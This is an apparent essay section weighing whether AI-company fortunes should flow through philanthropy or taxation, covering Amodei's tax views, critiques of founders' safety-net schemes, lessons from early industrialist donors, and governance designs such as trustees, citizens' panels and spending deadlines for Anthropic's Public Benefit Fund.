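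### Amodei on taxes, and the worry about gifts

Amodei's essay supports both philanthropy and taxation. He says rich people have an obligation to help, and criticises those in technology who call philanthropy useless, citing the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR as successes. But he notes that Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of the American economy, equivalent to $600 billion today, and that Musk had already passed that level. Amodei expects AI to create fortunes in the trillions, and concludes that a problem this large will require government intervention, probably through progressive taxes. He warns other billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, "they’ll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob".

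On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Steven Rattner, a former Obama adviser, gave an example of the concentration of wealth that Amodei fears. Herbst reports his estimate that the company's 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion, slightly more than the combined net worth of the poorest third of American families, 45 million in all. Many of those families owe as much as they own, so the comparison partly reflects how little they have.

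The January essay left the tax vague, and rejected "poorly designed wealth taxes" without describing a good one. Amodei was more specific in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), he said governments could fund a universal basic income by taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. This was a concession, since he would pay either tax, but he tied it to a condition that might not arise for years.

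Weeks argues in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that technology leaders are offering their own schemes in place of taxes. Altman, who once championed a basic income, now prefers to give people a share of computing power or company stock. Weeks replies that nobody can pay rent with computing power. Citizens can vote to change a public benefit, but as customers they have to accept the company's terms. If voters think generous founders are dealing with the problem, they may stop asking for a tax.

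There seems to be no direct evidence on whether gifts have this effect. The proposals don't fit the theory very well, because Musk wants the federal government to send out the cheques and OpenAI's policy paper recommends higher taxes on capital. Political spending is a better reason for suspicion. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, whom Weeks quotes, says technology leaders propose programmes that need a strong state while pushing for a smaller one.

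### New institutions or existing charities

Ransohoff argued in an essay on AI philanthropy that the new money needs many more people to start ambitious projects. Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz (2026), in *AI’s new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy*, reply that America already has 1.8 million nonprofits, many of them short of money and used to working with less. They point to MacKenzie Scott, whose large gifts to existing charities mostly went smoothly.

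They have an interest in the answer, because they help run JVS Bay Area, a job-training charity that would welcome such gifts. They say its 2025 graduates found work in less than a month on average, but they don't compare these graduates with similar people who had no training. The research on Scott's recipients measured the charities' finances, not how the people they serve fared. Scale is another difficulty. At Scott's typical $5 million a gift, giving away $40 billion a year would take 8,000 gifts, and she had supported only a little over 2,000 organisations by early 2025.

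Reich says rich technologists want to be effective, to give everything away in their lifetimes and to avoid hiring a large staff, and can usually manage only two of the three. He proposes that they give through organisations that already employ experts, such as Coefficient Giving, which has 180 staff and helps to fund Asterisk, the debate's host. Donors who can't decide could support GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people. Priya Shanker, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, suggests that new donors also learn from old foundations such as Ford and Hewlett, which have spent decades dealing with people who disagree.

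Whether AI company leaders or governments would choose better depends on the work being funded. Capable organisations already deliver cash transfers and vaccines and run food banks, and they could use more money. Far fewer work on defences against engineered diseases or independent tests of AI models, so donors may need to create new ones, as the Rockefeller and Ford foundations did when they set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines.

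### How far the industrialists' record applies

AI donors have more money than the early industrialists did relative to the economy, but less relative to the federal budget. Rockefeller's first $100 million for his foundation was about a quarter of 1% of the American economy's yearly output, while the $398 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic is more than 1%. But his gift equalled about a seventh of a year's federal spending, and theirs equals about an eighteenth, because government has grown so much. AI donors are less likely than he was to find a large public need that no agency is already trying to meet.

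AI company leaders may also have less time than earlier donors did. Rosenwald's school programme ran for about twenty years, and large harvests of new wheat in India came more than twenty years after Rockefeller's first work in Mexico. Those donors could change their methods as they learned. If AI disrupts work as quickly as Amodei expects, donors will have spent much of their money before a careful evaluation can show whether it helped. That is a reason to start with programmes that already have good evidence, such as cash payments, and to test new ones early.

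Most of the industrialists had also stepped back from business. Carnegie sold his steel company in 1901, before he paid for most of his libraries, and Rockefeller had stopped running Standard Oil in the 1890s. Duke is a closer match for the AI founders because he still led the power company whose shares supported his endowment. His hospitals did well anyway, but they had little effect on the price of electricity, whereas grants for AI policy or safety tests could directly affect the donor's company. The industrialists' successes are therefore better evidence about what AI founders might do for health or schooling than about what they would do for AI safety.

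### Mixed designs

Donors and governments could also share the decisions, in several ways that address different objections.

| Design | Problem it reduces | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Independent trustees | Donors favour their own companies | Voters can't remove the trustees |
| Citizens' panel | A few people with similar views decide | People abroad and in the future have no seat |
| Matched public money | Elected officials have no say | The donor picks the options, and poor places may miss out |
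| Spending deadline | Money sits unused for decades | The donor still chooses alone |

Anthropic already has independent trustees for the company, but not for its Public Benefit Fund. They include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, who according to Anthropic joined to help hold the company to its mission. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described the trust as a modest experiment, with a safeguard that let a large enough majority of stockholders change its powers. A similar body could run the fund, but it would need the power to refuse grants that mainly help Anthropic, and someone outside the company would have to choose its members.

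In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let a citizens' panel of 50 residents, chosen to reflect the population, give away €25 million of her inheritance. They divided it among 77 organisations. Anthropic's fund is about 2,500 times as large, which is too much for 50 part-time members to hand out grant by grant. A panel that size could instead decide how much should go to displaced workers, to health and to people abroad, and leave individual grants to specialists.

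A fund might match state spending, offering $1 for every $2 a state spent on helping people who lose their jobs to AI. The legislature would have to agree and would have a reason to watch the results. Rosenwald's schools were funded in much this way. But matching also gives the donor influence over public budgets, which Saunders-Hastings objected to in the Gates Foundation's support for states seeking education grants. A fund could offer poorer states better terms and let each state design its own programme.

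A spending deadline is the simplest rule to write down. If a $70 billion fund earned 5% a year after inflation, it could spend $3.5 billion a year forever, $5.6 billion a year for 20 years or $9.1 billion a year for 10. The Gates Foundation has set a closing date of 2045. A founder who expects AI to transform the economy within ten years has good reason to choose an earlier date, though a patient donor would want to keep some money for problems nobody has thought of yet.

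A donor who can cancel any of these arrangements keeps the final say. Anthropic hasn't decided how to govern its fund, so it could still adopt one or more of them. But as the fund's owner, it could dismiss a panel whose choices it disliked. To give up that power, it would have to transfer the shares permanently to a body it doesn't control.
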